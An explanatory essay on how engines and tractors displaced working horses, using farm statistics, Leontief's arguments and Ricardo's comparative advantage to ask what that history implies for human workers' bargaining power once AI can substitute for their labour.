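# What the fates of working animals after mechanization suggest about human bargaining power with AI

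## The comparison between working animals and human workers

A working animal is one that people keep mainly for its labour or service, rather than for meat, milk or company. Horses, oxen and donkeys pulled ploughs and carried loads for thousands of years. Dogs guarded and tracked, pigeons carried messages, and elephants moved timber. Engines took over much of this work, but slowly at first. For most of the nineteenth century, American horses worked alongside steam engines and railways, and their number kept growing. After cars, lorries and tractors arrived, most working horses disappeared within about two generations.

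People have worked beside machines for even longer, and over that time wages in the industrial countries have risen a great deal. Whether human workers could still meet the same fate as horses is an old question that AI has made practical. It is most pressing for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that can do essentially all the work people do. A human worker facing AGI would be in something like the position of a carthorse facing a lorry, except that people can own property, vote and refuse to cooperate. Economists and AI researchers who debate the comparison with horses mostly disagree about how much these differences matter.

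### What Leontief wrote

The comparison is usually associated with Wassily Leontief, an American economist who won the Nobel prize in 1973 for a method of tracing how each industry's output feeds into the others. Leontief was not the first to make it. Yale Brozen, an economist at the University of Chicago, mentioned it in a May 1965 lecture, which survives in edited form as Chicago Booth's *Don’t Fear Automation…Fear the Minimum Wage*. He listed among the popular fears of the day that computers would make people as obsolete as the tractor and the car had made horses. Brozen thought the fear was groundless. A computing pioneer had forecast "a decade or more of ruin and despair" in 1949, but American employment had since grown from 59 million to 71 million.

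Later writers give several dates for Leontief's version. Walsh (2023), in *More than programming?*, dates it to 1952, but the horse numbers beside it run to 1960, so they cannot come from a 1952 essay. Others give 1966 without a quotation, perhaps because the first volume of Leontief's *Essays in Economics* came out that year. The wording is well documented from 1979 onwards.

In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, an article based on testimony to Congress, Leontief (1979) used horses to mock a productivity statistic. Dividing a constant harvest by a falling number of horses makes the "productivity" of the horse rise steadily, even as the animal becomes an increasingly poor buy compared with the tractor. The measured productivity of telephone operators likewise rises as automatic exchanges replace them. Leontief argued that market forces would no longer spread the remaining work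 through shorter hours, as they had until the 1940s, and that people would have to do this by policy. He thought they could, because "human beings are not horses." They can reason, and in a democracy they can vote.

Leontief published a longer essay, *The Distribution of Work and Income*, in Scientific American in September 1982. The economics blog Conversable Economist quotes it at length in *Automation and Job Loss* (2016). Leontief predicted that human labour would lose its place as the principal factor of production, and described a prosperous Iowa farm. Fifty years earlier, the family had worked 75 or 80 hours a week with a team of horses. By 1982 it worked far fewer hours, and its labour, valued at the going hourly wage, perhaps earned less, but the return on its machinery more than made up the loss. The change was painless because the same family owned the labour and the capital. Conversable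 Economist points out that this example leaves out the people who stopped farming. Farming employed 25 to 30 per cent of American workers in the 1930s but only 2 or 3 per cent by 1982, so roughly nine in ten of the family's neighbours had left the land.

Leontief made the comparison most fully in a 1983 talk to the National Academy of Engineering, published in the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983) and reprinted by the blog Fabius Maximus (2015). He argued that a machine can in principle replace any worker who follows specific instructions, so the role of people in production must shrink as the role of horses in farming shrank when tractors arrived. Displaced workers have no more guarantee of another job than displaced horses had. Workers who accepted lower pay would only delay being replaced. A farmer could have put off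 buying a tractor by cutting his horses' oats, but tractors kept improving and rations could be cut only so far.

Leontief added two qualifications that later writers tend to omit. The first was that if horses had been able to vote and join a party, the outcome would have been very different, since Congress could have put 20 million unemployed horses out to pasture and charged it to the military budget. The second was that human creative imagination seemed to be beyond any machine. As a remedy, Leontief proposed shorter working time and income transfers from outside the market.

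*'Humans could go the way of horses'* (Edwards, 2026) describes the slogan in its title as a truncation of Leontief's 1983 talk. Leontief came very close to saying it, though. He told Time for *The New Economy*, a cover story by Charles P. Alexander published on 30 May 1983, "Human workers will go the way of the horse." The slogan is fair to how Leontief talked to reporters but less fair to his argument, in which the outcome depends on people being able to vote.

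### From failed forecast to revival

In 1982 Leontief saw American unemployment rising from one business cycle to the next. It stood above 10 per cent from September 1982 to June 1983, but the upward trend then ended. According to Conversable Economist, the rate was 5.5 per cent or lower during several stretches between the late 1980s and 2016. Income inequality did grow. Most economists therefore saw Leontief's warning as one of many false alarms. In 2016 the New York Times returned to the horse comparison in *Jobs threatened by machines* (Porter, 2016), which presented it as a once "stupid" concern that was only then gaining respect.

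Employment held up after 1982, which counts against Leontief's timing and should make anyone careful about announcing the end of work. But this is much weaker evidence about AGI. In *What would “peak human” look like?* (2015), the economist Brad DeLong argues that machines that replaced backs and fingers kept creating work for people because every earlier machine, from the potter's wheel to the assembly line, needed something to steer it, and only a human brain was good enough. That was still true after 1982, but AGI would by definition remove the need for a human brain. A writer in Commonweal made a related point with the story of the boy who cried wolf, in which repeated false alarms make the villagers complacent without affecting the wolf.

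DeLong also replaced "workers" with "horses" in the usual reassurance that scarcity will persist and most workers will still have useful tasks. An economist could have written the horse version in 1915 with equal confidence, and it would have been wrong, because at the margin the horse stopped being worth its feed and care. DeLong left open what would happen, in the human case, to people who own no property.

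The best-known modern treatment, *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* by the MIT researchers Brynjolfsson and McAfee, dates from the same year. It starts from the lump of labour fallacy, the mistake of thinking that there is a fixed amount of work. They suggest that someone in the early 1900s might have accused anyone worried about horses of a "lump of equine labor fallacy", and the horse's record up to then would have supported the accusation. Unlimited human wants don't guarantee demand for workers either. Demand for transport grew enormously in the twentieth century, but that growth did almost nothing to increase demand for horses.

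Brynjolfsson and McAfee then list differences between people and horses. People want some things that only other people can give them, such as a coach's encouragement or a good bartender's welcome. They can also own capital, vote and, if all else fails, revolt. Brynjolfsson and McAfee write that Leontief "missed a number of important differences", which is unfair with regard to voting, since he had been raising it since 1979. They also cut the words about agriculture and tractors from his 1983 sentence, which turns a remark about farm horses into one about horses in general. Their main addition is the emphasis on ownership, though they acknowledge that wealth is so concentrated that most people could not live on what they own. As an example of a remedy, they cite Alaska, where voters set up a fund that pays every eligible resident a share of the state's oil money, which came to $1,884 in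 2014.

By 2025 people were again comparing human workers to horses, this time in arguments about AGI, and in January 2026 the comparison reached the business press through a Goldman Sachs research note. Edwards reports that the analysts, Joseph Briggs and Sarah Dong, estimated that AI could automate 25 per cent of all work hours in the United States, that 6 to 7 per cent of jobs would be lost over the adoption period, and that unemployment would rise by about 0.6 percentage points at its peak. They estimated job losses from productivity gains using the historical relationship between the two. This is a reasonable way to forecast the effects of a technology similar to earlier ones, but it cannot detect a break in that relationship, which is the possibility the comparison with horses raises.

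### Three claims that need different evidence

Writers use the horse to support three claims, and evidence for one of them does little for the others.

One claim is that the value of a worker's labour can fall below the cost of the worker's upkeep. Upkeep is what it takes per day to keep a worker, animal or human, alive and able to work, including feed, shelter and other people's time. A family with a pony pays for hay, a field and a farrier, and someone spends an hour every morning caring for it, whether or not anyone rides that day. For a person, the wage that just covers upkeep is the subsistence wage. No economic law keeps a worker's earnings above subsistence, as the case of the horse shows. Walsh similarly says that new technologies have so far created enough new jobs overall, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.

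Whether the price claim applies to people depends on whether AI is a substitute for their labour or a complement to it. A machine is a substitute if more of it lowers the value of a worker's labour, and a complement if more of it raises that value. A station's ticket machine is a substitute for the clerk, while a good oven is a complement to the baker. One invention can be both, as the railway was for horses. It ruined the long-distance stagecoach but created plenty of work for horses carting goods to and from the station. Comparative advantage, which lets a weaker producer gain by specialising, did not save horses from being replaced, though many economists would say it leaves people something worth doing however good the machines get.

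A separate claim is that past usefulness does not secure future support. Farms, cities and armies had all depended on horses, but this did not protect the animals once engines were cheaper. The comparison with people is weaker here, because people have pensions, property rights and votes, which they keep after their work is no longer needed. The horse's fate is still a useful warning against relying on gratitude instead of those institutions.

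The remaining claim is that demand for labour can hold up for a long time and then fall quickly. By Brynjolfsson and McAfee's count, the number of American horses and mules grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, and by 1960 it had dropped by nearly 88 per cent. This claim is the most modest and the best supported. It defeats the argument that machines will never make people redundant because they never have, but it gives no reason to expect a fall, since demand that has held up for a long time can just as well keep holding up.

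### A job, a living and leverage

Debates about AI and work often conflate having a job, being provided for and having leverage, though it is easy to have one without another. A carthorse in 1900 had a job, and its owner fed it for that reason. A retired police horse has no job but still lives well. Neither horse has any leverage, because it can do nothing if its owner runs out of money or patience. Among people, a courier whom the firm could replace within hours has a job but almost no leverage. Pensioners have considerable leverage without jobs because they vote in large numbers.

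Leverage here means bargaining power, the ability to get better terms because the other party would lose something if one refused. The only plumber in town has leverage when a pipe bursts. Leverage depends on each side's outside options, meaning what each would get without an agreement. A tenant with a second flat lined up can turn down a rent increase, while a tenant with nowhere to go usually pays. The other side's options matter as much as one's own. If a second plumber moves to town, the first loses most of that leverage despite being just as skilled. AI could weaken employees' bargaining power in the same way, well before it takes their jobs, by giving employers an alternative.

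Leontief's examples separate having work from having a living more clearly than much of the later writing does. In one, an Iowa family did less paid work and lived better because it owned the machines. In another, horses that could vote would have had no work but a comfortable pasture. The differences Brynjolfsson and McAfee list between humans and horses can be divided in the same way. A taste for human company keeps some people in jobs, while capital gives its owners a living without one. Votes and revolts give people leverage to get a living when their labour no longer earns it.

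### How near a general substitute is

These points apply only if AI becomes a general substitute for human labour, as the combustion engine did for the horse's. At the end of 2026, AI systems can do a large share of the skilled work that people do at a computer. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the best public models succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025. These are largely software tasks with answers that a tester can check, so the result is weak evidence about work such as nursing or roofing. Creative imagination, which Leontief exempted, no longer looks so safe. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a geometry conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed in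 1946, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (May 2026).

Forecasts of when AI could replace human workers differ by more than a decade. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. It gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as a median date for full automation. Part of the gap exists because AI research is one occupation, while full automation covers all of them. The rest comes from disagreement about how fast success in AI research would spread to other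 occupations.

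## How horses lost their work

Steam engines at first increased the demand for working horses. In Britain the number of horses at work kept rising for about seventy years after the first passenger railways opened. It began to fall only when engines became small and versatile enough to do nearly everything a horse could. It fell quickly in towns but slowly on farms, mostly because a farm horse did many different jobs.

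### Steam created work for horses

Canals came before railways and affected horses' work in much the same way. A horse on a towpath can move about fifty times the load it can pull in a cart, which made carriage cheap and led merchants to send far more goods. The number of horses in the country at least held steady, although some people had expected canals to leave many carting horses without work. It is hard to say whether the canal routes themselves ended up with more horses than before.

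Railways looked like a greater threat to horses' work, because a locomotive needed no horse to pull it. Where a line ran alongside a coach road, the coaches disappeared almost at once. Twenty-nine coaches ran between Liverpool and Manchester in early 1830, four a year later, and one two years after that, according to *A horse-drawn society?* (2008), an essay drawing on the historian F. M. L. Thompson's work. Doncaster, which had depended on changing horses for passing coaches, had 258 horses in 1839 and 60 in 1845, five years after the railway arrived.

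The new work of carting to and from stations more than made up for these losses. Thompson compared railways without carts and carriages to stranded whales. In 1839 George Sherman, one of the big coach owners, expected the new cabs and omnibuses to employ as many horses as the long-distance coaches had. His forecast was far too low. The number of British horses in commercial passenger transport rose from 103,000 in 1851 to 464,000 in 1901, and the number pulling freight rose from 161,000 to 702,000. Each horse omnibus needed eleven horses a day.

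Horse prices also rose. In 1872 the London and South Western Railway paid £54 17s for a type of horse that had cost it £44 10s five years earlier, an increase of 23 per cent. The company was bidding up the price because its trains had created so much work for horses.

The number of working horses in England peaked at 3.25 million in 1901, according to the economic historian Gregory Clark's *A Farewell to Alms* (2006), which cites Thompson's *Nineteenth-Century Horse Sense* (1976). By then steam had replaced horses for long-distance haulage and driving machinery, but they still ploughed, pulled wagons over short distances, towed canal boats and worked in mines. At most about a third were farm horses, since Vision of Britain's *Generalised Categories for Horses as reported by the Agricultural Census* lists 1.09 million horses used for agriculture in all of Great Britain in 1901.

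Clark reports that fewer than 2 million horses were left by 1924. Farm horses account for only a small part of this loss. Britain still had 784,000 of them in 1931, 28 per cent fewer than in 1901. The First World War, in which Britain lost more than 484,000 horses, explains some of the rest. The number of freight horses kept rising after 1901 and reached 832,000 in 1911, so the earliest losses probably came in passenger work, where electric trams were spreading fast. The railway companies' own horses, which moved wagons around yards and delivered goods in town, peaked later. *The Fall of the Railway Horse* (2016) gives their number as 27,826 in 1913 and 9,077 in 1945, and the last one retired in 1967.

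### American towns gave up horses first

Unlike the steam engine, the petrol engine was light enough to go wherever a horse went. A motor van could load at the station and stop at the customer's door, so it took over the short journeys that railways had created for horses.

American towns gave up horses very quickly. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode 2001), the most detailed economic study of the American changeover, reports 3.45 million horses off the farm in 1910, 2.13 million in 1920 and 380,000 in 1925. The number fell by 89 per cent in fifteen years, and most of the fall came in the last five. The 1925 figure is an official's estimate, but the change in land use supports it. The cropland used to feed animals in cities and mines fell from 14 million acres in 1915 to 2 million in 1930.

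New York's fire brigade gave up its last horses in the same period, after using them for more than fifty years. Microsoft recounts on its company blog that teams of men and boys had pulled the engines before the horses came, and that firemen of an earlier generation had fought hard to keep horses out.

Farms replaced their horses much more slowly. The number of horses and mules on American farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918, sixteen years after tractors went on sale. The number old enough to work, at three years and over, peaked at 20.7 million in 1923. The number of draft animals declined steadily from 1925 and fell below 3 million by 1960. Tractors supplied 11 per cent of the pulling power on American farms in 1920, 65 per cent in 1940 and 97 per cent in 1960.

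Farmers needed at least as much pulling power as before while horses were losing their work. The total available on American farms grew more than four and a half times between 1910 and 1960, while the area of harvested cropland stayed about the same, and tractors supplied all of the growth.

### Why the early tractor could not replace a farm's horses

The first tractors were too big. *Economic History of Tractors in the United States* (White 2008) describes steam tractors that weighed over 30,000 pounds, sank into all but very dry soil, and sometimes exploded. The first petrol tractors, on sale from 1902, weighed nearly as much. Henry Ford's Fordson of 1917 was the first small tractor to succeed, and a price war in 1922 cut its price from $625 to $395.

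The Fordson was good at ploughing, which needed more power than any other job on the farm. Many farmers kept one or two extra horses just for ploughing. The tractor replaced those horses, but the rest of the team still had work to do.

Much of that work was in row crops such as maize (corn) and cotton. These crops need weeding while they grow, which farmers did by pulling a cultivator, a set of small blades, between the rows. A horse could walk between the rows without harming the plants. The Fordson sat too low to pass over the plants, and its wheels were in the wrong place. *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* (Gross, 2017) cites a 1922 study which found that tractors of this type could do 77 per cent of the field operations in growing grain but only 38 per cent of those in row crops.

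The same study calculated that, on a maize farm, the jobs the tractor could not do required four to six horses, while the whole farm could run on five or six. A farmer who bought a tractor could therefore sell two horses at most, and perhaps none. Gross concludes that such a tractor could not have replaced the horses on these farms "at any price". A machine that does only some of a horse's jobs cannot replace the horse, however cheap the machine is, if the remaining jobs still need the horse.

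International Harvester's Farmall changed this. The company built about 200 prototypes in 1924 and began selling the tractor commercially in 1925. It stood high enough to pass over growing plants, and farmers could set its wheels to fit between the rows. It also had a power take-off, a turning shaft that drove the machine being towed. Ford had no such project, and International Harvester nearly dropped its own. The company's executives voted in 1921 to stop paying for it, and it survived only because the president found special funds.

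Gross tests this explanation with county records. Between 1925 and 1930, tractors spread faster in counties with more wheat, while the amount of maize made no difference. Between 1930 and 1940, after general-purpose tractors had arrived, they spread faster in counties with more maize, and the amount of wheat no longer made a difference. The pattern remains when Gross allows for the main rival explanations: farm size, local prices, credit and government relief. Olmstead and Rhode reach a similar view less directly. They estimate that larger farms explain about 8 per cent of the rise in tractor adoption between 1920 and 1960, and that cheaper tractors and fuel relative to farm wages explain another 22 per cent. They attribute most of the remainder to better machines and the spread of information, but they infer this from what is left unexplained, so Gross's evidence is more convincing.

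Later improvements let tractors take over the horse's remaining jobs one by one. Rubber tyres, introduced in 1932, made tractors useful for hauling. A small tractor that International Harvester began selling in 1934 could replace a farmer's only horse or mule, and White credits it with starting the spread of tractors in the South. Olmstead and Rhode conclude that by the early 1940s most farms no longer needed horses.

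Europe followed the same order, but later. Moser (2022) writes in *Working animals* that tractors did not outnumber animal-drawn machines in Switzerland until after the Second World War. Moser adds that engines had an advantage from the start, since they could run all day without food or rest. This mattered little while engines were clumsy, but it became decisive once they were nearly as versatile as the animals.

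### Twenty years of horses and tractors together

On many farms horses and tractors worked side by side for years. Olmstead and Rhode give the percentages of American farms with each combination:

| Year | Animals only | Both | Tractors only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 53.0 | 18.6 | 4.5 | 23.9 |
| 1945 | 38.8 | 25.0 | 9.5 | 26.8 |
| 1950 | 30.5 | 23.7 | 23.2 | 22.6 |
| 1954 | 17.4 | 20.4 | 37.6 | 24.7 |

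In 1940, tractors supplied nearly two-thirds of the power on American farms, but four-fifths of the farms with a tractor still kept horses or mules. Fewer than one farm in twenty had a tractor and no animals. By 1954, farms with only tractors were the largest group, although using tractors and animals together could easily have looked like a stable arrangement in 1940.

The overlap lasted so long partly because tractors could not yet do everything and partly because horses became cheap. Horses work for many years, so their number cannot shrink quickly when demand drops, and their price falls instead. After adjusting for inflation, the price of a grown horse in 1925 was less than half what it was in 1915. Tractors also helped lower the price of hay, which made horses cheaper to feed. Each tractor sold therefore made keeping horses a little more attractive to the next farmer.

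Horse prices fell even in places with hardly any tractors. In Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi, only 1.3 per cent of farms had a tractor in 1925, but horse prices there had halved since 1920. Horses had lost their work in the cities and on northern farms, and the market for them was national. Caterpillar's dealers in California shipped the horses they took in part exchange to the South, to keep them off the local market. Cheap horses then delayed the spread of tractors in the South by making it harder for a new machine to pay for itself.

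Olmstead and Rhode argue that horses and tractors had similar costs in the 1920s because the price of horses had fallen until horses were worth keeping. The similar costs therefore showed that the market for horses was working, but gave little indication of how long farmers would keep using them. Earlier historians had compared the costs and taken the small difference as a sign that the tractor was only a slight improvement.

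### Dobbin's q

Horse breeders saw what was coming well before the number of horses fell much. Olmstead and Rhode measure this with a ratio that they jokingly call "Dobbin's q", after the traditional name for a carthorse:

$$q = \frac{\text{price of a grown horse}}{\text{cost of rearing a colt to working age}}$$

The joke refers to Tobin's q, which compares an asset's market price with the cost of making a new one. If factories sell for more than they cost to build, it pays to build another, but if they sell for less, it is better for an investor to buy an existing one.

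Suppose it costs $150 to rear a colt for three years and a grown horse sells for $100. Then q is about 0.67, and the breeder loses $50 on every foal. But a grown horse is still worth keeping as long as its work pays for its upkeep, because the money for rearing it has already been spent. There are therefore two thresholds. People stop breeding horses when the value of a horse falls below the first, and stop keeping the horses they have when the value of a horse's work falls below the second, which is lower. Clark makes the same distinction when he writes that by the end a horse's wage did not cover its feed, and certainly not the cost of breeding a replacement.

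American horses passed the first threshold early. Dobbin's q and the share of foals in the herd both fell sharply in the early 1920s. A lasting 10 per cent fall in q was associated with a fall of roughly 7 to 9 per cent in the number of foals relative to the herd, spread over about three years. In six important breeding states, the number of licensed stallions and jacks (the male donkeys that sire mules) peaked around 1915, and by the mid-1920s it was typically less than a third of its level ten years earlier. The Department of Agriculture warned of a coming shortage of work animals. In 1931 it calculated that breeders were producing only half of the 1.3 million foals a year that farms needed to maintain their stock of work animals.

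Farmers kept working the horses they already had, and the animals' average age rose from about 9 years in 1923 to more than 12.5 in 1935. By the mid-1920s, horses made up only 15 to 30 per cent of the new pulling power farmers acquired, although they still supplied most of the power in use. A count of working horses in 1923 would have shown a record number, even though breeders had been leaving the business for several years.

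### Horse numbers adjusted, but human numbers would not

Owners decided how many horses there would be. When horses stopped being profitable, owners bred fewer of them, and most of the decline came from not replacing animals that died. This partly protected the remaining horses, because fewer young animals competed with them for work. In the mid-1930s, q recovered a little and so did breeding.

Nobody adjusts the number of people in this way. Clark finds that richer people in England left more surviving children before 1800, so human numbers did once respond to income. That link has gone in rich countries. Figures Clark cites from six of them, including Britain and the United States, show no relation between a household's income and the number of children in it in 1980 or 2000. Even if people had fewer children because work was scarce, it would take about twenty years to affect the number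 of workers, and those already alive would still need a living. A fall in demand for human labour would therefore affect wages, hours and unemployment long before it affected population.

The price of horses is a better guide than their number to what people might experience with AI. The price halved between 1915 and 1925, when the number of working animals was still close to its peak. A horse's price is not equivalent to a wage, because it reflects all the work buyers expect from the animal in future and so can fall before the value of a day's work does. Even so, the number of horses working in 1925 gave little indication of how much their prospects had worsened.

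The nearest human equivalent of breeding is training. A student who spends six years learning a profession is betting, as a horse breeder did, that the result will be worth more than it cost. If AI lowered the expected value of a profession, applications to train for it could collapse while everyone already in it still had a job. But unlike a foal that is never bred, a student who decides against one profession can train for another.

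The tractor displaced people as well as horses. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that by 1960 American farms needed at least 1.7 million fewer workers than they would have needed with horses. According to White, many of the people who left farming after the Second World War found work in factories and services in the cities. Horses displaced from farms had no similar alternative, because motor vehicles had already replaced them in the towns. How well displaced workers fared therefore depended on whether there was other work that the new machines could not do.

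### How sudden was the fall?

The best-known recent version of the horse argument is about how quickly engines replaced horses. In *Horses*, a short talk posted online on 8 December 2025, Andy Jones, one of the first researchers hired at the AI company Anthropic, argues that "Equivalence to horses was sudden." He says that engines improved steadily for two hundred years while horses noticed nothing, and that 90 per cent of American horses then disappeared between 1930 and 1950.

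Jones's dates are wrong. Olmstead and Rhode's tables show animal power on American farms falling from 16.5 million horsepower in 1930 to 7.7 million in 1950, a drop of about 53 per cent. No region had a drop as large as 70 per cent. Horsepower is not quite the same as a count of animals, but the difference is far too small to explain the gap between 53 and 90 per cent. Town horses don't explain it either, since nearly all of them had gone by 1925. There was a fall of about 90 per cent, but it took from 1918 to 1960, roughly twice as long as Jones allows. Jones also says that 93 per cent of the 25 million horses of 1920 had gone "not very long after", but by 1960 the number had fallen by only about 88 per cent.

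Railways began changing the demand for horses in the 1830s, before engines replaced them. Horse numbers rose partly because of the engine.

National figures make the decline of working horses look gradual because they combine collapses that happened at different times in different places and kinds of work. American towns lost 82 per cent of their remaining horses between 1920 and 1925. In the four southern states where the tractor came late, animal power fell by less than a quarter in the thirty years after 1920 and then by 63 per cent in the ten years after 1950. The decline also sped up across American farms as a whole, where animal power fell by 18 per cent in the 1930s, 43 per cent in the 1940s and 61 per cent in the 1950s. The timing depended on economic conditions and government policy as well as engineering, since the Depression made tractors harder to afford and the government limited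 their production during the Second World War.

Jones's other examples fit the argument better than horses do. In 2000, a chess grandmaster could expect to win 90 per cent of games against a computer, and ten years later to lose 90 per cent. Chess is a single task with a single measure of skill, so a steadily improving machine soon goes from clearly worse to clearly better. The second example is Jones's own job, a large part of which was answering new colleagues' technical questions. Anthropic's AI model Claude began to answer some of them in December 2024, and within six months Jones was getting 80 per cent fewer. By then Claude was answering 30,000 questions a month, compared with the 4,000 that Jones and other long-serving staff had once handled. As with power on the farm, demand grew and the machine met all of the increase.

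But answering questions was only part of the job, as Jones says. A town horse that pulled a van all day had one task, like the chess player. A farm horse had many, and kept its place until a machine could do nearly all of them. How quickly AI replaces people therefore depends less on how fast it improves at any one task than on how many tasks a job contains and how well the work can be divided. An employer can often divide human work more easily than a farmer could divide a horse's. If AI does half the work of an office of ten, the employer may be able to keep five people to do the rest. The maize farmer could not keep only half the horses, because weeding alone needed almost the whole team.

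Jones hopes people will get the two decades that horses supposedly had, but expects much less. Although horses in fact had four decades, Jones could still be right about people, because some of what slowed the tractor has no equivalent in AI. Manufacturers had to build millions of tractors, and each farmer had to find the money for one, whereas a company can start using an AI model the day it comes out. Farmers also had a reason to keep using horses they had already paid for, but an employer has to keep paying wages to keep its staff.

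## Why comparative advantage did not keep horses employed

By the early 1940s a tractor could do nearly every job on an American farm better than a horse could, but the horse still had a comparative advantage in some of them. A producer has a comparative advantage in making something if it gives up less of other output to do so than another producer would. Even a producer that is worse at everything almost always has a comparative advantage in something. The English economist David Ricardo showed in 1817 that this is enough for two producers to gain by dividing the work between them, and economists often cite his result as a reason people will always have something useful to do. Horses also had useful work to do, but farmers stopped keeping them because that work came to be worth less than their upkeep.

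### What Ricardo showed

Ricardo's example was trade between England and Portugal. A unit of cloth took a year's work by 100 men in England and 90 in Portugal, and a unit of wine took 120 men in England and 80 in Portugal. Portugal had an absolute advantage in both goods, meaning it needed less labour to make each. But to make a unit of wine, England had to give up 1.2 units of cloth, while Portugal gave up only about 0.9. If England makes two units of cloth, Portugal makes two of wine, and they trade one unit of cloth for one of wine, each country ends up with a unit of both. England then uses 200 men instead of the 220 it would need to make both goods itself, and Portugal uses 160 instead of 170.

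More generally, suppose one producer needs $a$ hours to make a unit of X and $b$ hours to make a unit of Y, and another needs $a'$ and $b'$. If

$$\frac{a}{b} < \frac{a'}{b'}$$

then the first producer has the comparative advantage in X and the second in Y. Both gain from specialising at any price of X, measured in units of Y, that lies between the two ratios. Jacob Viner's *Studies in the Theory of International Trade* adds that the two producers' costs need not even be in comparable units. One can therefore compare a horse's hours with a tractor's, although an hour of one costs nothing like an hour of the other.

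The arithmetic works if each good takes the same labour per unit however much a country makes, cloth is equally good wherever it comes from, trade costs nothing, and everyone has work. Ricardo also assumed that workers and capital stay in their own country. He wrote that if they could move freely, it would be better for English capitalists and for consumers in both countries to make both the cloth and the wine in Portugal. England's comparative advantage in cloth would then not have helped anyone who stayed behind. The equivalent assumption was false for horses, because a farmer could use the land that grew their hay for something else.

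The result also doesn't guarantee any particular wage. Suppose English workers had been ten times slower at both jobs, needing 1,000 men for the cloth and 1,200 for the wine. The ratio would still be 1.2, and England would still do best to make cloth and trade it for wine, but its workers would have about a tenth as much to live on. If that were too little to feed them, they would starve even though they had specialised in the product in which they had a comparative advantage.

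### One horse and one tractor

Suppose a horse can plough 1 acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile), while a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. Each acre ploughed means 5 fewer ton-miles hauled if the horse does it and 10 fewer if the tractor does. The horse therefore has the comparative advantage in ploughing, even though it is worse at both jobs.

Suppose a farmer has one tractor, one horse, three acres to plough today, and neighbours who will pay for haulage. Working alone, the tractor ploughs for three-fifths of the day and hauls 20 ton-miles in the rest. If the horse ploughs one of the acres, the tractor has time to haul 30. The horse therefore adds 10 ton-miles by ploughing and would add only 5 by hauling, so it is better used for ploughing, as Ricardo's rule implies.

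A horse can have a comparative advantage and still not be worth keeping. Suppose its upkeep is $1 a day (the prices here are invented). If haulage earns 12 cents a ton-mile, the extra 10 ton-miles bring in $1.20, and the farmer gains 20 cents a day by keeping the horse. If haulage earns 8 cents, they bring in 80 cents, and the farmer saves 20 cents a day by getting rid of it. The break-even price is 10 cents, and the horse's comparative advantage is the same at all three prices.

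The break-even price changes if the tractor gets better:

| What the tractor can do in a day | Ton-miles the horse adds | Break-even price per ton-mile |
|---|---|---|
| 5 acres or 50 ton-miles | 10 | 10 cents |
| 5 acres or 100 ton-miles | 20 | 5 cents |
| 10 acres or 50 ton-miles | 5 | 20 cents |
| 10 acres or 100 ton-miles | 10 | 10 cents |

A tractor that improves only at hauling makes the horse more valuable, because every acre the horse ploughs now frees the tractor to haul twice as much. Railways helped horses in much the same way, by taking over long-distance haulage and leaving the carting to them. A tractor that improves only at ploughing makes the horse less valuable, because the horse then adds just 5 ton-miles whichever job it does and has no comparative advantage left. The Farmall was this kind of improvement, because it made tractors good at weeding, the job for which maize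 farmers had kept their horses.

If the tractor gets twice as good at both jobs, the break-even price stays at 10 cents, which makes the horse look safe. But the price of haulage would not stay where it was. Suppose anyone can put another tractor to work for $6 a day, including fuel, repairs and the cost of the machine. Competition will push the price of haulage down towards $6 divided by 50, or 12 cents a ton-mile. Once the same $6 buys 100 ton-miles, the price heads for 6 cents, and the horse's contribution is worth 60 cents a day. When farmers can get as many tractors as they want, a horse is worth keeping only if

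$$\text{horse's upkeep} < \text{tractor's daily cost} \times \frac{\text{acres the horse ploughs}}{\text{acres the tractor ploughs}}$$

The right-hand side is $1.20 with the original tractor at $6 a day, $1 at $5, which is the break-even point, and 80 cents at $4. For hauling, the fraction would be a tenth instead of a fifth, so ploughing is still the job where the horse is most likely to be worth having. The farmer can use comparative advantage to choose the horse's job, but has to compare the two costs to decide whether to have the horse at all.

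However good tractors become at both ploughing and haulage, a day's ploughing by a horse still frees a tractor to haul 10 ton-miles. Horses still became too expensive to keep because that haulage lost value relative to their upkeep. A horse needs hay, a stable and somebody's time, and better tractors do not make all of these cheaper as fast as they make haulage cheaper.

Olmstead and Rhode note that farmers had to feed their horses whether or not the animals worked, while an idle tractor burns no fuel. If a horse costs $1 a day to keep and works one day in three, it has to earn $3 on each working day to cover its upkeep.

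### Hay became cheaper, but human time did not

Land is the most obvious resource that horses and people could have competed for. According to Olmstead and Rhode, a mature farm horse ate the crop from about three acres a year. Between 1880 and 1920, draft animals on farms consumed roughly 22 per cent of American cropland's output, and those in cities and mines consumed another 5 per cent. The cropland needed to feed horses and mules peaked at about 93 million acres in 1915 and fell to 5 million by 1960. Around 1910, farm horses and mules also used the equivalent of 80 million acres of pasture, most of which later went to dairy cows and beef cattle.

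This was an enormous transfer of land away from horses, but hay became cheaper as they disappeared, because tractors raised farm output and fewer horses were left to eat it. The remaining horses cost less to feed each year and still lost their jobs, so the transfer doesn't show that expensive feed drove them out.

Horses lost their jobs partly because the value of their work fell faster than the price of feed. Suppose feed makes up half of a horse's $1 daily upkeep. If the price of feed halves, upkeep drops to 75 cents. But if a better tractor has meanwhile cut the value of the horse's daily work to 70 cents, the farmer still sells the horse. If that value falls below 50 cents, the farmer would sell the horse even if feed were free.

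The rest of the explanation is that horses took up human time. Olmstead and Rhode cite official estimates that Americans spent 792 million hours looking after farm horses in 1944 and 109 million in 1960. The 1944 figure equals about 400,000 people working full-time at feeding, mucking out and harnessing. Repairing and maintaining tractors and their equipment took only about 100 million hours more in 1960 than in 1944. By 1944, farmers were also already saving about 1.1 billion hours a year compared with 1917–21 because they had fewer horses and mules to grow feed for.

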